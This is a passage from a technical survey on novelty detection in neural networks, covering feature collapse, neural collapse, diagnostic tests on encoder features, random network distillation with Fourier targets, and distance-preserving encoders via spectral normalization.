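and the first part depends on the labels, so it is a data-fit term in another place. They add that if step 2 were right, ordinary Gaussian processes would always learn correlations that reach very far, and their fits would look almost like straight lines. In practice they do not.

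A case with two training inputs shows how much of the argument survives. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their features, with $\rho = 1$ when the features are identical. If both labels are 1, the full penalty works out to

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1-\rho+s}{1+\rho+s},$$

and if the labels are 1 and −1, it has the same size and the opposite sign.

| | Penalty, equal labels | Penalty, opposite labels |
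|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$, $s = 0.1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\rho = 0.9$, $s = 0.1$ | −1.15 | 1.15 |
| $\rho = 0.99$, $s = 0.01$ | −2.30 | 2.30 |

Merging two inputs with the same label lowers the penalty without limit, while merging inputs with different labels raises it. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the labels restrain the encoder, but it still has an incentive to merge inputs that share a label. Discarding information the labels do not need does not hurt an ordinary classifier, but it improves this objective.

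The proof does not fully establish feature collapse, because every term involves only training inputs. An encoder that squeezes the training data together will probably squeeze the surrounding inputs too, as it did with the grid of points in the plane, but the objective does not require this. The $-N/2$ step also assumes Gaussian noise, an assumption that image classifiers do not satisfy.

The experiments are consistent with the argument but don't isolate the cause. Ober and colleagues trained a deep kernel on 200 points along a line, from five random initializations. The data-fit term settled near −100 each time, as the theorem predicts. In an ordinary Gaussian process the correlation between points fell with distance, but in the deep kernel it stayed close to 1 everywhere. Runs with less correlation also ended with a lower marginal likelihood. Training on small random batches reduced the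 problem.

With images, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel models on CIFAR-10 and used their uncertainty to detect house numbers from SVHN. The two models had AUROCs of 49.8% and 87.6% with an unconstrained encoder, and both reached about 96% with an encoder constrained to preserve distances. However, the unconstrained encoder was a VGG-19 and the constrained one a Wide ResNet, so some of the difference may come from the architecture. The model whose uncertainty separated house numbers from objects no better than chance still classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so high accuracy on familiar test data is no evidence against collapse.

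### Neural collapse

Long training can also shrink the features of each class to nearly a single point. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) describes this effect, called neural collapse, which sets in after the training error has stopped improving but while the loss is still falling. The class means move as far apart as possible, with equal lengths and equal angles between them. The weights of the last layer line up with these means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

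They track the first of these effects with the ratio

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their own class means and $\Sigma_T$ the covariance around the overall mean. The ratio is the share of the total variance that lies within classes. They count a layer as collapsed when it falls below 0.2.

Neural collapse concerns the training inputs, while feature collapse concerns inputs unlike them, and either can occur without the other. The table below compares three encoders on the four training inputs used earlier and the novel inputs $U$ and $V$.

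| What the encoder keeps | Features of the "plus" inputs | Features of the "minus" inputs | Variance within classes | $U = (1, 10)$ | $V = (10, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1, 2 | −1, −2 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Sign of the first coordinate, times 3 | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| The same, and how far $x_2$ lies outside the range −1 to 1 | (3, 0) twice | (−3, 0) twice | 0% | (3, 9) | (3, 0) |

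The second and third encoders show complete neural collapse, since they map each class to a single point. The second merges both novel inputs with the "plus" class, but the third preserves $U$ because it ignores $x_2$ only within the range seen in training. Neural collapse leads to feature collapse when the encoder ignores the same differences outside the training range that it learned to ignore inside it. This is plausible for many inputs, because an encoder that removes all variation within a class has to be insensitive to many kinds of difference, but it does not follow for every input.

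The ratio can be computed without novel data, and Jimenez and Katzfuss use it as a stand-in for feature collapse. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell below 0.2 well before the last layer. With spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, it fell below 0.2 only at the last layer. But a high ratio does not rule out feature collapse. If every training photograph was taken in daylight, brightness at night contributes nothing to either covariance, and an encoder that drops it has the same ratio as one that keeps it.

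There is only weak evidence that tighter classes make novelty harder to detect. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without an added loss that pulls features towards their class centres. The average AUROC over three novel datasets was 93.7% with the added loss and 94.8% without it. The comparison used one random seed, and the results with the added loss had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points over five seeds, so the 1.1-point gap could be chance. Earlier work that Ray cites found the opposite tendency, as scaling features to unit length caused early neural collapse and improved detection.

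### Comparing feature densities

The first test checks whether novel inputs land where familiar ones do. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use the following procedure:

1. Run the training images through the encoder and collect their last-layer features.
2. For each class, compute the mean and covariance of the features, which define one Gaussian.
3. Add up the Gaussians, weighted by class frequency, to get a density over the feature space.
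4. Compute the log density for familiar images held out from training and for novel images, and plot both as histograms.

They reason that if the encoder maps novel images to the same places as familiar ones, the density is high for both and the histograms overlap. Their familiar images were handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and their novel images showed clothing. The histograms overlapped for LeNet and VGG-16, which lack residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). The histograms were separate for a ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalization.

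Clear separation proves that the features of these novel images differ from the familiar ones, because identical features would have identical densities. Overlap is weaker evidence of merging, because different features can also have the same density. For example, with the encoder that keeps the first coordinate, the "plus" class has features 1 and 2. Its Gaussian has a mean of 1.5, so both features have a log density of about −1.4. $U$ also gets −1.4, but because it really has merged with (1, 1), while $V$ gets about −145. A single Gaussian may also fit a class badly and give high density to regions that contain no training features.

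When Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the experiment, the histograms for VGG-16 again overlapped, but the AUROC was still 93%. An overlap that looks bad in a plot may involve only a minority of the novel images, so a report should give a number with the plot. But the AUROC is an average, and for an alarm the images in the overlap matter most. A designer should look at each of them and check whether the system handles it correctly.

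### Measuring distances on chosen pairs

The second test uses pairs of inputs with a known difference. A bi-Lipschitz encoder, which neither shrinks nor stretches distances beyond fixed factors, satisfies

$$K_L\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le K_U\, d(x, x')$$

for every pair, where $d$ is a distance between inputs and $K_L$ is greater than zero. The ratio of feature distance to input distance then never falls below $K_L$. For the encoder that keeps the first coordinate, the ratio is $8/8 = 1$ for $V$ and its nearest training input, but $0/9 = 0$ for $U$ and its nearest. The average of the two is 0.5 and hides the failure, so the report of such a test should include the lowest ratios and the pairs that produced them.

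A ratio near zero for one pair proves that the encoder merges that pair, but any number of high ratios can't rule out merging in untested pairs, because $K_L$ is the minimum over all pairs.

Choosing $d$ is hard because pixel distance can be a poor measure of how much the meaning of an image has changed. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not what it shows, while a small obstacle on a road changes few. A practical substitute is to choose pairs of images by meaning and compare their feature distances with each other. For example, a designer could photograph a floor with and without a puddle and measure the feature distance between the two images. Suppose it is 0.3, while two ordinary photographs of the dry floor are typically 2.0 apart. The puddle then changes the features less than everyday variation does, so no threshold on a feature-based score will reliably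 detect it. This comparison also avoids the problem of units, since multiplying all the features by ten leaves it unchanged.

The test can also be done without pairs, by averaging over the training set. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, restate the condition, from earlier work, that the average squared distance from a new input to the training data should be about the same in feature space as in input space. In the worked example, this average is 104.5 for both $U$ and $V$ in input space. In feature space it is 102.5 for $V$ but only 3.5 for $U$, the same as for the training input (1, 1).

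### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. Here it learns to tell familiar inputs from novel ones using a weighted sum of those features. If it succeeds on images it did not train on, the features must contain information that distinguishes the two groups. With the one-coordinate encoder, a cut-off at 5 easily separates inputs like $V$ from familiar ones. No probe can do better than chance on inputs like $U$, which resemble the training data in $x_1$ but have $x_2$ near 10.

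A linear probe's failure is less conclusive. If the novel inputs have features near 10 and −10, with the familiar ones in between, no single cut-off separates them, but a more flexible classifier would. Running a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one distinguishes this case from real merging.

Only a probe's accuracy on held-out images counts, because with 640 features, some linear boundary will perfectly split almost any 641 images, even if their labels are random. Held-out accuracy can still be misleadingly high if the two sets of images differ in file format, cropping or scaling, because the probe may use that difference instead of the content. For this reason, van Amersfoort and colleagues stress that the house-number images must go through exactly the same preprocessing as the familiar ones.

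The probe also has an advantage over the alarm because it trains on examples of the novelty. If the probe succeeds, the features retain the information, but a random-prior method trained only on familiar data may still give those features a low score. Ray trained a small classifier on three numbers computed from the network, including the distance to the nearest class, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and both noise and house numbers as the novel examples. The classifier's AUROC on house numbers was 91.6% with this training, and 92.2% when Ray used only noise as the novel examples. These results come from one seed, and a probe on three summary scores gives little evidence about the features themselves, so the probe should use the full feature vector.

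### Repeating the tests by layer

Since a later layer cannot separate what an earlier one has merged, information about the input can only shrink with depth. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, express this as a chain of inequalities,

$$H(x) \ge H(z_0) \ge H(z_1) \ge \dots,$$

where $z_i$ are the activations of layer $i$ and $H$ is entropy. They find that density estimates from shallow layers flag more inputs as novel than those from deep layers.

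Running the same test at several depths can show where the merging happens. In the digit experiment of Jimenez and Katzfuss, the AUROC for VGG-16 rose from 93% at the last layer to 100% at an intermediate one. The intermediate features therefore still separated clothing from digits, and the later layers merged some clothing with digits. The test should also include the raw input as layer zero. If a probe fails there too, the encoder is not the cause. Either the probe is too weak or the two sets of images hardly differ.

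A rise in a linear probe's accuracy at a deeper layer is not a sign of an error. Later layers cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange what remains so that a linear boundary separates it better.

Shallow layers also have many more activations, which makes densities hard to estimate. Postels and colleagues first reduce the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. This can hide novelty, because it first drops directions in which the training data never vary, and a novel input may differ in exactly those directions. Running a probe or a distance test on the unreduced activations guards against this.

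### Why one novel dataset is not enough

The results of all these tests depend on which novel inputs the designer supplies. The one-coordinate encoder passes every test on inputs like $V$ and fails them on inputs like $U$, and the third encoder in the table does the reverse. Results on real images also vary with the novel inputs. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC for feature density of 97.9% on house numbers but 91.3% on the objects of CIFAR-100, which look more like the familiar images. Ray's best model separated pure noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly but reached only 90.8% on a selection of CIFAR-100 classes.

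The gap can be much larger. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, which contains images from unknown classes, feature density reached 59.4% with a ResNet-50 and 63.2% with a wider version. Lu and colleagues found the epinet little better than chance on the same images, but that result did not show whether the features or the classifier were at fault. Feature density's low scores make collapse more likely, though poorly fitting Gaussians could also produce them. A distance test or a probe on the same images could help distinguish the two explanations.

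The number of test images also limits the conclusion. If none of 300 independent images of puddles collapses, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such images would. That figure applies only to puddles under the same conditions, not to glass on the floor, for example. It also applies only to this set of weights, so the designer has to rerun the tests after any further training of the encoder.

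## When the features differ and the novelty score is still low

A novel input can get a low novelty score even when its features are far from those of every training input. The encoder has preserved the difference in that case, but the predictor overgeneralizes. It has learned the random target so well that its output also matches the target on inputs far from the training data. The first worked example contained a small case of this at $x = 1.5$, where all three ensemble members agreed because their trained parts interpolated the priors exactly.

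### Data on a ring

Jeong and colleagues begin by stating what a novelty score should do. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from an input to its nearest training input. The score separates covered inputs from uncovered ones if there are two distances $r_{\text{in}} < r_{\text{out}}$ and two levels $\epsilon < \gamma$ such that

$$\rho(x) \le r_{\text{in}} \Rightarrow s(x) \le \epsilon, \qquad \rho(x) \ge r_{\text{out}} \Rightarrow s(x) \ge \gamma.$$

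A threshold between $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ then flags every input beyond $r_{\text{out}}$ and none within $r_{\text{in}}$. The criterion does not constrain the scores between the two radii, and it needs a distance that suits the task. Jeong and colleagues use it as a diagnostic and do not claim that any method satisfies it in general.

Standard RND fails the criterion on a very simple data set of points on a circle. After training, it scored the whole plane and correctly gave high scores to some regions outside the circle. The empty centre is farther than $r_{\text{out}}$ from every training point, yet its scores overlapped with those on the circle.

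A likely reason is that small random networks are often close to linear over the range of the data. A linear function's value at the centre of a circle is the average of its values on the circle. If the target and predictor are both nearly linear, fitting the circle is enough to get the centre right. Tests of an alarm should therefore include novel inputs that lie between familiar ones. For example, if a robot has practised at both ends of a table but never in the middle, a test that only used objects from another room would not reveal the problem.

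### What the score tends to in a wide network

Jeong and colleagues derive a formula for the RND score under two simplifying assumptions. The first is that each output of the random target is an independent draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel $k_t(x, x')$, the covariance of that output's values at $x$ and $x'$. The second is that the predictor is so wide that training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel $\Theta_p$, the neural tangent kernel. $\Theta_p(x, x')$ measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the predictor's output at $x$.

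The derivation has three steps:

1. After training, the predictor's output at $x$ is a weighted sum of the target's values at the training inputs $X$. The weights are $A_x = \Theta_p(x, X)\,(\Theta_p(X,X) + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. They depend on the predictor and the training inputs but not on the target.
2. The error on one output is therefore the target's value at $x$ minus this weighted sum. Its mean is zero, and its variance follows from the covariances in $k_t$.
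3. The score averages the squared errors over $m$ independent outputs, so as $m$ grows it tends to that variance.

The result is

$$s(x) \to A_x K_t A_x^\top + k_t(x,x) - 2\,k_t(x,X)\,A_x^\top,$$

where $K_t$ holds the covariances of the target between all pairs of training inputs. The term $k_t(x,x)$ is the variance of the target at $x$, which would be the whole score if the predictor always returned zero. The term $A_x K_t A_x^\top$ is the variance of the predictor's weighted sum, so a predictor that extrapolates wildly raises the score. The subtracted term measures how much the weighted sum has in common with the target's true value at $x$. Overgeneralization occurs when the subtracted term nearly cancels the other two at an input far from the data.

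### One training point

Suppose the only training input is $x = 1$, both kernels are linear, $k_t(x,x') = \Theta_p(x,x') = x\,x'$, and $\lambda$ is zero. The target is then a straight line through the origin with a random slope. The weight is $A_x = x$, and the score is

$$x^2 + x^2 - 2x \cdot x = 0$$

for every $x$. One example fixes the slope, so the predictor is exactly right everywhere and the score is zero at any distance.

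Now replace the target by one whose values at two inputs have correlation $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, and keep the linear predictor.

| | x = 1 (training) | x = 1.1 | x = 3 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $A_x$ | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Score, linear target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second target's correlation with its value at 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
| Score, second target | 0 | 0.02 | 9.19 | 26.00 |

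The last two scores are so large because a linear predictor extrapolates steeply. A predictor whose weights fade with distance would score less, but only down to a limit. For one training point and a target with variance 1, write $k$ for the correlation between the target's values at $x$ and at the training point. The formula then rearranges to

$$s(x) = (A_x - k)^2 + (1 - k^2).$$

The first part depends on how well the predictor's weight matches the target, while the second is the same for any weight and so sets the minimum score. At $x = 3$ this minimum is 0.98 for the second target. For a smoother target with correlation $\exp(-(x-x')^2/800)$ it is only 0.01, so a well-matched predictor could have a score of almost zero at the same distance. More training points lower the minimum, but it still depends only on the target and the training inputs. This matters for design because the designer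 can choose the target freely, whereas the predictor's kernel is hard to know in advance.

### Which patterns leave an error behind

With many training inputs, it helps to split the target's values into patterns. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of the matrix $\Theta_p(X,X)$ is a pattern of values across the training inputs, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how easily the predictor learns that pattern. Jeong and colleagues show that pattern $i$ contributes

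$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i + \lambda}\right)^2 u_i^\top K_t\, u_i$$

per output to the expected squared error that remains on the training inputs. The squared fraction is a filter set by the predictor. It is nearly zero for easy patterns and close to one for hard ones. The other factor is the target power, the amount of the target's variation that lies in that pattern.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the target's total power of 10 is split between an easy pattern with eigenvalue 10 and a hard one with eigenvalue 0.01. The filters are about 0.0001 for the easy pattern and 0.83 for the hard one. The two contributions add up to about 0.002 if the hard pattern has a power of 0.001, and about 0.83 if it has a power of 1. Standard RND typically uses the same architecture for target and predictor, so the target's variation tends to lie in patterns the predictor learns easily.

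This decomposition is weaker evidence than the formula for the score because it describes the error on training inputs, and an alarm needs that error to be low. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, that error vanishes for any target, but the error on novel inputs may not. Jeong and colleagues argue that the same structure governs the error on other inputs, but the lemma doesn't prove this.

### Random Fourier targets

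Their remedy replaces the random target network with cosines of random frequency. Output $j$ of the target is

$$g_j(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j),$$

with $b_j$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and each component of $\omega_j$ Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\alpha$. The covariance of such a target is $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2)$. The bandwidth $\alpha$ thus sets how far apart two inputs must be before the target's values there are nearly unrelated. The formula for the score still holds, since it needs only the covariances and not a Gaussian target. The target is also cheap. In a two-dimensional test setting it took 192 stored numbers, against 8,512 for the random network.

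Jeong and colleagues first checked the formula on the two moons, a toy set of 150 points on two interlocking arcs. On a grid over the plane, they compared the score the formula predicts with the actual score of a trained predictor. The correlation was about 0.65 with 4 outputs, 0.97 with 64 and 0.99 with 256, and it hardly changed with the predictor's width. This supports the formula in two dimensions, but they leave higher dimensions to later work.

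In maps of the score over several such toy sets, standard RND gave low scores in areas away from the data, and the Fourier target separated those areas more clearly. Four different covariance shapes gave similar maps, so the benefit seems to come from the covariance fading with distance and not from its exact form. A small $\alpha$ gave scores that rose close to the data but were noisy, while a large one blurred the boundary. Distributional RND, an earlier variant that trains the predictor against ten random networks and corrects the score for their spread, did not reliably give high scores inside holes in the data.

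The larger experiments measure how well an agent does its task. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, and the novelty score penalises actions unlike those in the log. The table shows average returns on D4RL, a standard collection of such logs, scaled so that a random agent scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | Locomotion (18 logs) | AntMaze (6 logs) |
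|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC, which has no random network | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| RND with a network target | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Distributional RND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| RND with a Fourier target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The Atari experiments use the novelty score as a bonus for reaching new situations and compare the agents by their learning curves. The agent with the Fourier target kept improving on *Montezuma's Revenge* while the others levelled off, but on *Frogger* it was only competitive with them. The numerical returns, 22.8 on *Freeway* and 17.1 on *Frogger* after a million steps, cover only this method and come from a test of how many outputs it needs.

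Return is an indirect measure of detection. A penalty can help an agent by having a better scale or smoother gradients, and the ReBRAC row shows that an agent can do as well on AntMaze with no novelty score. Jeong and colleagues also chose the bandwidth separately for each log, with values from 1 to 3 for locomotion and from 0.001 to 0.1 for AntMaze. At a bandwidth of 0.001, the target's values at two inputs 0.01 apart have a correlation of $e^{-50}$, so it is doubtful that the score there measured familiarity in the sense an alarm needs.

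Someone building an alarm has no return to tune the bandwidth on. Jeong and colleagues suggest starting from the median distance between training inputs after standardizing each dimension. Half that distance did about as well as the best bandwidth found by search on 10 of 17 locomotion logs. On all 17, at least one of a half, a third or a fifth of the distance did about as well as the best. A shorter bandwidth makes the score respond more to variation that doesn't matter for the task, so the builder has to weigh missed novelty against false alarms.

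### Ensembles extrapolate in the same way

Zanger and colleagues prove that replacing RND with an ensemble makes no difference on average in infinitely wide networks. If the predictor, the target and the ensemble members share an architecture and a distribution of starting weights, half the expected squared RND error at any input equals the variance of an infinite ensemble. The factor of a half arises because the predictor and the target both start out random, and it does not change how inputs rank by novelty.

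The ensemble's variance has the same form as the score Jeong and colleagues derived, with the network's covariance in place of $k_t$. If that covariance makes the centre of a ring predictable for RND, an ensemble of the same networks will also have low variance there.

With a finite number $K$ of outputs, the RND score is also distributed, up to the same factor, like the variance among $K + 1$ independently trained networks. The relative standard deviation of that variance is $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 71% for 4 outputs and 18% for 64. With 4 outputs, about 9% of random draws give a score below a quarter of the expected value at a given input. Running the alarm again on the same input does not correct an unlucky draw, because the target is drawn once and stays fixed. Using more outputs makes such low scores less likely, although in networks of ordinary width the outputs share hidden layers and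 may not be fully independent.

As a check, Zanger and colleagues trained small networks on 10 points and compared a 512-output RND model with 512 separate networks at 5,000 test points. The discrepancy between the two fell steeply as the networks got wider.

None of this can show whether a learned encoder has collapsed. In the infinite-width limit, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel stays fixed. The kernel depends on the architecture but not on the labels, so the network learns no features and training cannot collapse them. The proof also takes the inputs as given. If those inputs come from a collapsed encoder, the theorem can still hold exactly, and RND and the ensemble both give a score of zero to a new input that the encoder maps to the same features as a training input. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the equivalence carries over to networks that learn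 features.

### Network priors that are too simple

The formula shows that a smooth random network can make a poor target, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that common ones are too smooth. They plotted randomly initialized ReLU networks over the range of a small regression task, and the functions were nearly straight lines. The values at distant inputs were therefore strongly correlated, much like those of the linear target above, so fitting the prior at the data also cancelled it in the gaps.

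They then measured the effect on eight standard regression datasets. In each, they sorted the inputs by one column, held out the middle third as novel, and trained ten networks on the rest, without labels, to cancel ten frozen priors. The AUROC in the table is for separating familiar inputs from those novel inputs on which a separate predictor made large errors. The last column is the correlation between the spread and the size of that predictor's error.

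| Source of the spread | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks on resampled data, no prior | 73.4 | 0.30 |
| ReLU-network priors | 74.9 | 0.18 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 84.4 | 0.18 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 80.2 | 0.19 |

Cosine priors, built like the Fourier target, were clearly better at flagging inputs that the predictor got badly wrong. The gain was largest on a power plant dataset, where the AUROC rose from 60.8 with network priors to 90.7 with cosine priors at the shorter length scale, 0.25. The same setting reached only 60.3 on a robot arm dataset. It was also the best of the settings tried, so a designer who has to choose a length scale beforehand should expect somewhat worse results. Scores from cosine priors correlated with error no better than those from network priors, and the plain ensemble's scores correlated best. How far a score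 exceeds the threshold is therefore a poor guide to how large the system's error will be.

A shorter length scale does not always help. When agents explored without any reward, the best scale was 1 in a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 for a simulated runner with a 17-dimensional state. Diaz-Bone and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of cancelling a rapidly varying prior in many dimensions, even where there are data. Their agents received numerical descriptions of the state, not camera images, and they warn that such simple smoothness assumptions may be limiting in higher dimensions or with learned features.

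They also describe a problem specific to agents that learn the long-term value of actions. Such an agent trains on its own estimate of the next state's value, which includes the prior, so the prior adds noise to the training target. In a cart-and-pole task, the resulting uncertainty was almost the same in frequently visited and unfamiliar states. A separate network trained only to cancel the prior kept the uncertainty low in frequently visited states and higher elsewhere.

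### Telling overgeneralization from collapse

A low score on a novel input doesn't by itself show which of the two failures caused it, but a distance measured on the features can. For a random network that reads features, the check is as follows:

1. Collect held-out familiar inputs and novel inputs, and compute the features of both.
2. For each input, measure the distance from its features to the nearest training features.
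3. Compute the AUROC of this distance and of the novelty score on the same inputs.

| Feature distance separates the novel inputs? | Novelty score separates them? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No fault on these inputs |
| Yes | No | The score, through overgeneralization or a badly scaled target |
| No | No | Feature collapse, which a probe on the features can confirm |
| No | Yes | A distance that suits these features badly |

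Suppose familiar inputs are rarely more than 1.2 from their nearest training features, and a novel input is 4.0 away but scores 0.15, below the novelty threshold of 0.40. The encoder has kept this input apart from the training data, so retraining the encoder would not address the fault.

The random target can be evaluated at any input, which helps narrow the fault down further. If its outputs at the novel input and the nearest training input are almost the same, the target varies too little, and the designer should check the scaling of its inputs or shorten its bandwidth. If the outputs differ a lot and the score is still low, the predictor has extrapolated correctly, and a target with higher frequencies will be harder to copy. Either change also tends to raise the scores of fresh familiar inputs, so the designer has to reset the threshold afterwards. If the distance separates every novel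 test set, the designer can also use it directly as the alarm, but this requires storing the training features and searching them for each new input.

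## Constraining the encoder to preserve distances

When an encoder gives novel inputs the same features as familiar ones, no change to the score can help, and the encoder has to be trained differently. The usual approach, taken by four methods from 2020 and 2021, is to constrain the encoder so that inputs far apart keep features far apart. None of the four was designed for random priors, but a random prior can be applied to the features of encoders built in the same way.

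### Distance awareness

In 2020, Liu, Lin and colleagues, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, called a model distance aware if

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, X)\big),$$

where $u$ is some summary of the model's prediction, such as its variance, $d$ is the distance from the input to the training data $X$, and $v$ is an increasing function. An ordinary classifier lacks this property. Its confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, and an input unlike any training example can lie very far from that boundary.

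Liu and colleagues split distance awareness into two requirements. The output layer must become less certain as features move away from the training features, and the encoder must preserve the distances between inputs when it maps them to features. A random prior on the features is one candidate for the output layer, but it does not make the encoder preserve distances.

Because $d$ is the average squared distance to the training inputs, it equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. It can therefore be smaller in an empty region than at the training inputs themselves. For training data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, $d$ is 1 at the empty centre and 2 on the circle. For an alarm, the distance to the nearest training input, which Jeong and colleagues used in their criterion, is a safer choice.

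### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues also argue that a good model must be distance aware. Training data cover only part of the input space, and outside that part the true labels could be anything. They therefore look for the prediction that minimizes the worst-case loss, as if an opponent chose the true labels after the model made its prediction.

With the Brier score, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over classes. Suppose there are two classes and the model predicts 0.9 and 0.1. If the unlikely class turns out to be true, the loss is $0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62$. A prediction of 0.5 for each class loses 0.5 whichever class is true, and every other prediction does worse in its worst case. So the best prediction outside the training domain is uniform. Inside it, the model should keep what it has learned. The total loss is a sum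 over the two regions, so the two solutions combine into

$$p(y\mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x) + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K},$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain and $K$ is the number of classes. If a classifier with ten classes gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a mushroom, and $q$ is 0.2, the result is $0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$.

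The argument proves that the best worst-case prediction depends on $q(x)$, so a model needs some measure of how familiar an input is. It gives weaker support for using distance as that measure, because a density or a novelty score could also supply $q$. The proof also takes $q$ as given and does not determine which distance between images or sentences is the right one.

### What the two bounds prevent

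A bi-Lipschitz encoder keeps the ratio of feature distance to input distance between two positive constants, $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, since two different inputs can never get the same features. Without the upper bound, the encoder could be oversensitive, so that an invisible change in a few pixels moves the features a long way and makes new inputs from the training distribution look novel.

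Each bound is easy to satisfy alone. An encoder that returns the same features for every input satisfies the upper bound, and one that multiplies every input by a million satisfies the lower. Networks made of residual blocks offer a way to get both. A residual block computes

$$f(x) = x + g(x),$$

where $g$ is a small trainable network and the bare $x$ is the shortcut connection. Suppose that $g$ is $a$-Lipschitz in every block, with $a$ below 1. The proof for $n$ blocks has three steps:

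1. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the difference $x - x'$ equals $[f(x) - f(x')] - [g(x) - g(x')]$. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert + a\lVert x - x'\rVert$, which rearranges to $(1-a)\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert$.
2. The triangle inequality also gives $\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le \lVert x - x'\rVert + \lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert \le (1+a)\lVert x - x'\rVert$.
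3. The output of each block is the input of the next, so the factors multiply, and for the whole network $h$

$$(1-a)^n\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le (1+a)^n\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The table gives the factors for ten blocks. The last column is the upper factor divided by the lower one, which limits how much the encoder can distort one distance relative to another.

| $a$ | Lower factor | Upper factor | Upper divided by lower |
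|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.95 | $10^{-13}$ | 795 | $8 \times 10^{15}$ |

The encoder that kept only the first of two coordinates shows that the lower factor can occur. Let every block have $g(x_1, x_2) = (0, -a x_2)$, which is $a$-Lipschitz. With $a = 0.5$, each block halves the second coordinate. The novel input (1, 10) starts at a distance of 9 from the training input (1, 1). The distance is 4.5 after one block and 0.009 after ten, the smallest values the bound allows. With $a = 1$, a single block deletes the second coordinate, so $a$ must be strictly below 1.

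Keeping $a$ below 1 is therefore not enough in a deep network. To hold the lower factor at about 0.35, $a$ has to shrink roughly as $1/n$. With $a = 0.02$, fifty blocks have a lower factor of 0.36 and an upper factor of 2.7, but each block can change its input only slightly. The lower factor describes the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same difference. A network whose blocks shrink different directions may preserve distances much better, so a tiny lower factor means that the bound gives no useful guarantee, but it is not evidence of collapse.

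The bound also depends on the choice of distance. The proof adds $x$ to $g(x)$ and measures both with the same distance, so for an encoder that starts from pixels the bound preserves only pixel distance, which can be small even when the meaning changes a lot. Liu and colleagues nevertheless expect the condition to make feature distances reflect meaning rather than raw pixel differences.

### Spectral normalization

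To keep $g$ from stretching distances, the designer limits the weights inside it. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm. A ReLU never stretches distances. If $g$ has several layers, their limits multiply. Spectral normalization keeps the spectral norm of each matrix under a chosen coefficient $c$, and runs after every training step:

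1. Keep a vector $u$ for each matrix $W$, with random values at the start of training.
2. Compute $v = W^\top u$ and divide it by its length.
3. Compute $Wv$. Its length $\hat\lambda$ is the estimate of the spectral norm, and $Wv/\hat\lambda$ becomes the new $u$.
4. If $\hat\lambda$ is greater than $c$, replace $W$ by $cW/\hat\lambda$. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

Steps 2 and 3 are one round of power iteration. Each round stretches $v$ most along the direction that $W$ stretches most, so $v$ turns towards that direction.

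A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has spectral norm 2. If $u$ starts out pointing equally along both coordinates, the first round gives an estimate of 1.84 and the second 1.99. The estimate can be too low but never too high. With $c = 0.95$, rescaling after the first round leaves a norm of $0.95 \times 2/1.84 = 1.03$, which breaks the condition. Training usually corrects this, because $u$ carries over from step to step while the weights change only a little. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient.

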